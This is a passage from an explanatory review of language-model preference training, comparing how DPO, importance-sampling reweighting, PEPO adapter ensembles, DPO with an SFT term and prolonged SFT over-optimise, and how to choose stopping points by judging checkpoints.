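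This freedom doesn't explain why quality rises before it falls. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, suggest that DPO's tie to the reference model works at the start and then weakens. When the margin is small, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − margin / 2 + margin² / 8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term penalises large changes. If the model in training had written the answers in the pairs, the squared term would on average push in the same direction as a real KL penalty. This condition holds at the start of training when the answers come from the reference model. Later, the model writes different answers, but the squared term still measures change only on the old ones.

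Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an example of four answers. As beta falls from 1 to 0.05, the ideal model's probability of giving the best answer rises from 18% to more than 99.9%. The squared term pushes in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty when beta is high, but at low values the two diverge quickly and can even push in opposite directions.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the current model's probability of writing both answers, divided by the reference model's, and caps this weight to prevent extreme values. In the notation of the DPO loss, the weight is exp(D(chosen) + D(rejected)). If training has lowered the two log-probabilities by 4 and 8, the weight is exp(−12), or about 0.000006. Pairs whose answers the model has stopped writing therefore have almost no further effect on training. The researchers report that the weighting reduces over-optimisation,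 especially at low beta.

### DPO over several epochs

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tracked DPO over longer training runs. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the trained model's answers to 805 prompts against those of its starting checkpoint. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on every base model.

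This looks inconsistent with *Zephyr*, whose best model had three epochs of DPO, but the settings differed. Barla and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 1e-5, while *Zephyr* reports a peak learning rate of 5e-7. The number of epochs alone does not determine when performance peaks.

Barla and colleagues' remedy, PEPO, relies on disagreement between models:

1. Split the preference pairs into two to four separate subsets.
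2. Train one small LoRA adapter on each subset, with a slightly modified DPO loss.
3. When writing an answer, calculate every adapter's probability for each possible next token.
4. Keep the lowest probability for each token, then rescale so that they sum to one.

Suppose one adapter gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Taking the lower probability for each token gives 60%, 10% and 5%, which rescale to 80%, 13% and 7%. The token that both adapters favour gains probability, while those that only one favours end up below the probability that adapter gave them. If the adapters make different errors when generalising to unseen answers, taking the minimum removes most of those errors.

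With two data subsets for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, PEPO's win rate rose and then stabilised. Too many subsets made the smaller models worse because each adapter had less data. The researchers also proved that PEPO needs data covering only a good model's answers, whereas DPO's guarantee needs data covering everything any candidate model might write. The proof assumes a finite set of prompts and answers with no generalisation between them, so the experiments are better evidence of how PEPO performs on language models.

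The method has to run several adapters for every token, and it doesn't produce a single checkpoint that developers can train further.

### Adding an SFT term to DPO

A simpler remedy is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss. In theory, this removes much of the freedom that lets probability escape. Recall the three models that have the same DPO loss on data in which A beats B 80% of the time:

| A | B | C (not in the data) | SFT loss |
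|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.19 |
| 4% | 1% | 95% | 3.50 |

The SFT term favours the model that stays close to the data. It would do so even if C were the best answer, so it also limits how far a model can improve beyond the chosen answers.

Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with this combination and with χ²PO, a version of DPO with a heavier penalty for making answers much more likely than they are under the reference model. The table gives each method's win rate over the starting checkpoint, measured at that method's best epoch.

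| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO + SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, and all runs used the same random seed. The table reports only the best epoch for each method, so it cannot show which method declines least afterwards.

It is also a weak test of the SFT term. Barla and colleagues applied that term with a weight of only 0.005 to both the chosen and the rejected answers, as an estimate of the source of the data. At the start of training, with beta at 0.1, DPO gives each answer a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The SFT term is therefore a tenth as strong, or weaker still if the software averages over tokens. It exceeds DPO only on pairs with a margin of about 3 or more. A larger term on the chosen answers alone might do better or worse. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, such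 a hybrid did better than plain DPO on dialogue but worse on Reddit summaries.

### Stopping at the right time

Held-out loss, the usual signal for when to stop training, is an unreliable guide to when quality peaks. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and that checkpoints with higher losses often won more. In the 2024 experiments, a model's win rate had little relationship with either its loss or the share of pairs it ranked correctly. IPO was a partial exception, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

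Early stopping seems feasible, although Barla and colleagues rule it out on the grounds that developers cannot monitor the quality of answers during training. Developers can save checkpoints, sample answers from each and have a model judge them. In the paper, generating and judging answers from the 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of ordinary training. The prompts should be separate from those in the final test, and the judge's biases can still affect which checkpoint appears best.

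### Prolonged SFT on the chosen answers

Few studies plot SFT on chosen answers and preference optimisation side by side over many epochs. Researchers usually fix the length of SFT in advance. Stiennon and colleagues used one epoch for their supervised models, Gao and colleagues used two, and *Zephyr* tried one to three. Claims about what happens when SFT runs longer therefore rest mostly on theory and indirect evidence.

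In theory, SFT should level off once the model matches the mix of chosen answers, because nothing pushes it further. That end point can be very close to the starting checkpoint. If that checkpoint wrote both answers in each pair, ideal SFT drifts by at most 0.193, compared with 45 to 69 for the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries. SFT on chosen answers would normally level off long before it drifted far enough for quality to fall.

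Stricter selection can bring over-optimisation back. If developers sample many answers and run SFT on the one with the highest reward model score, an ideally trained model would match best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues showed can over-optimise. For best-of-n, they fitted the gold-standard reward as R(d) = d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The damage comes from the choice of training answers, and a longer SFT run only brings the model closer to them.

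Prolonged SFT can still make a model overfit, because most datasets have only one chosen answer per prompt. If the starting checkpoint gave that answer a log-probability of −40, memorising it completely means a drift of 40 on that prompt, which is comparable with DPO's. On new prompts, the model may then reuse memorised phrases or lose variety. Held-out loss is a better warning sign for SFT than for DPO, because it rises if the model gives new chosen answers less probability. But it is an imperfect guide to quality, as Ganguly and colleagues found that further SFT made a model more reliable even after its loss had levelled off.

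SFT can also make a model worse, because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. When those answers are poorer than the model's own, as in the experiments of Geng and colleagues and in *Olmo 3*, more training brings the model closer to them. Quality may rise before it falls, as it did for the student copying a weaker teacher in the geometric example, but it stops falling at the teacher's level, whereas DPO's loss doesn't limit the decline in this way.

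The length of SFT can also affect later DPO. *Zephyr* reports that after more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. In Li and colleagues' work on security flaws, by contrast, DPO did better after five epochs of SFT than after one. They sampled new pairs from the SFT model, while *Zephyr* used a fixed public dataset. Extra SFT may have moved the Zephyr model away from the answers in its pairs, which would make DPO less effective from the start at keeping the model close to the reference model.

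A direct test would be to train two copies of one checkpoint, one with SFT on the chosen answers and the other with DPO on the same pairs, for perhaps ten epochs each and at a range of learning rates. Every quarter of an epoch, researchers would judge newly generated answers and record drift and held-out loss. If the chosen answers are at least as good as the model's own, SFT's win rate should flatten while DPO's falls. If SFT's win rate also fell, a rise in its held-out loss would point to overfitting, while a steady loss would point to a flaw in the chosen answers.
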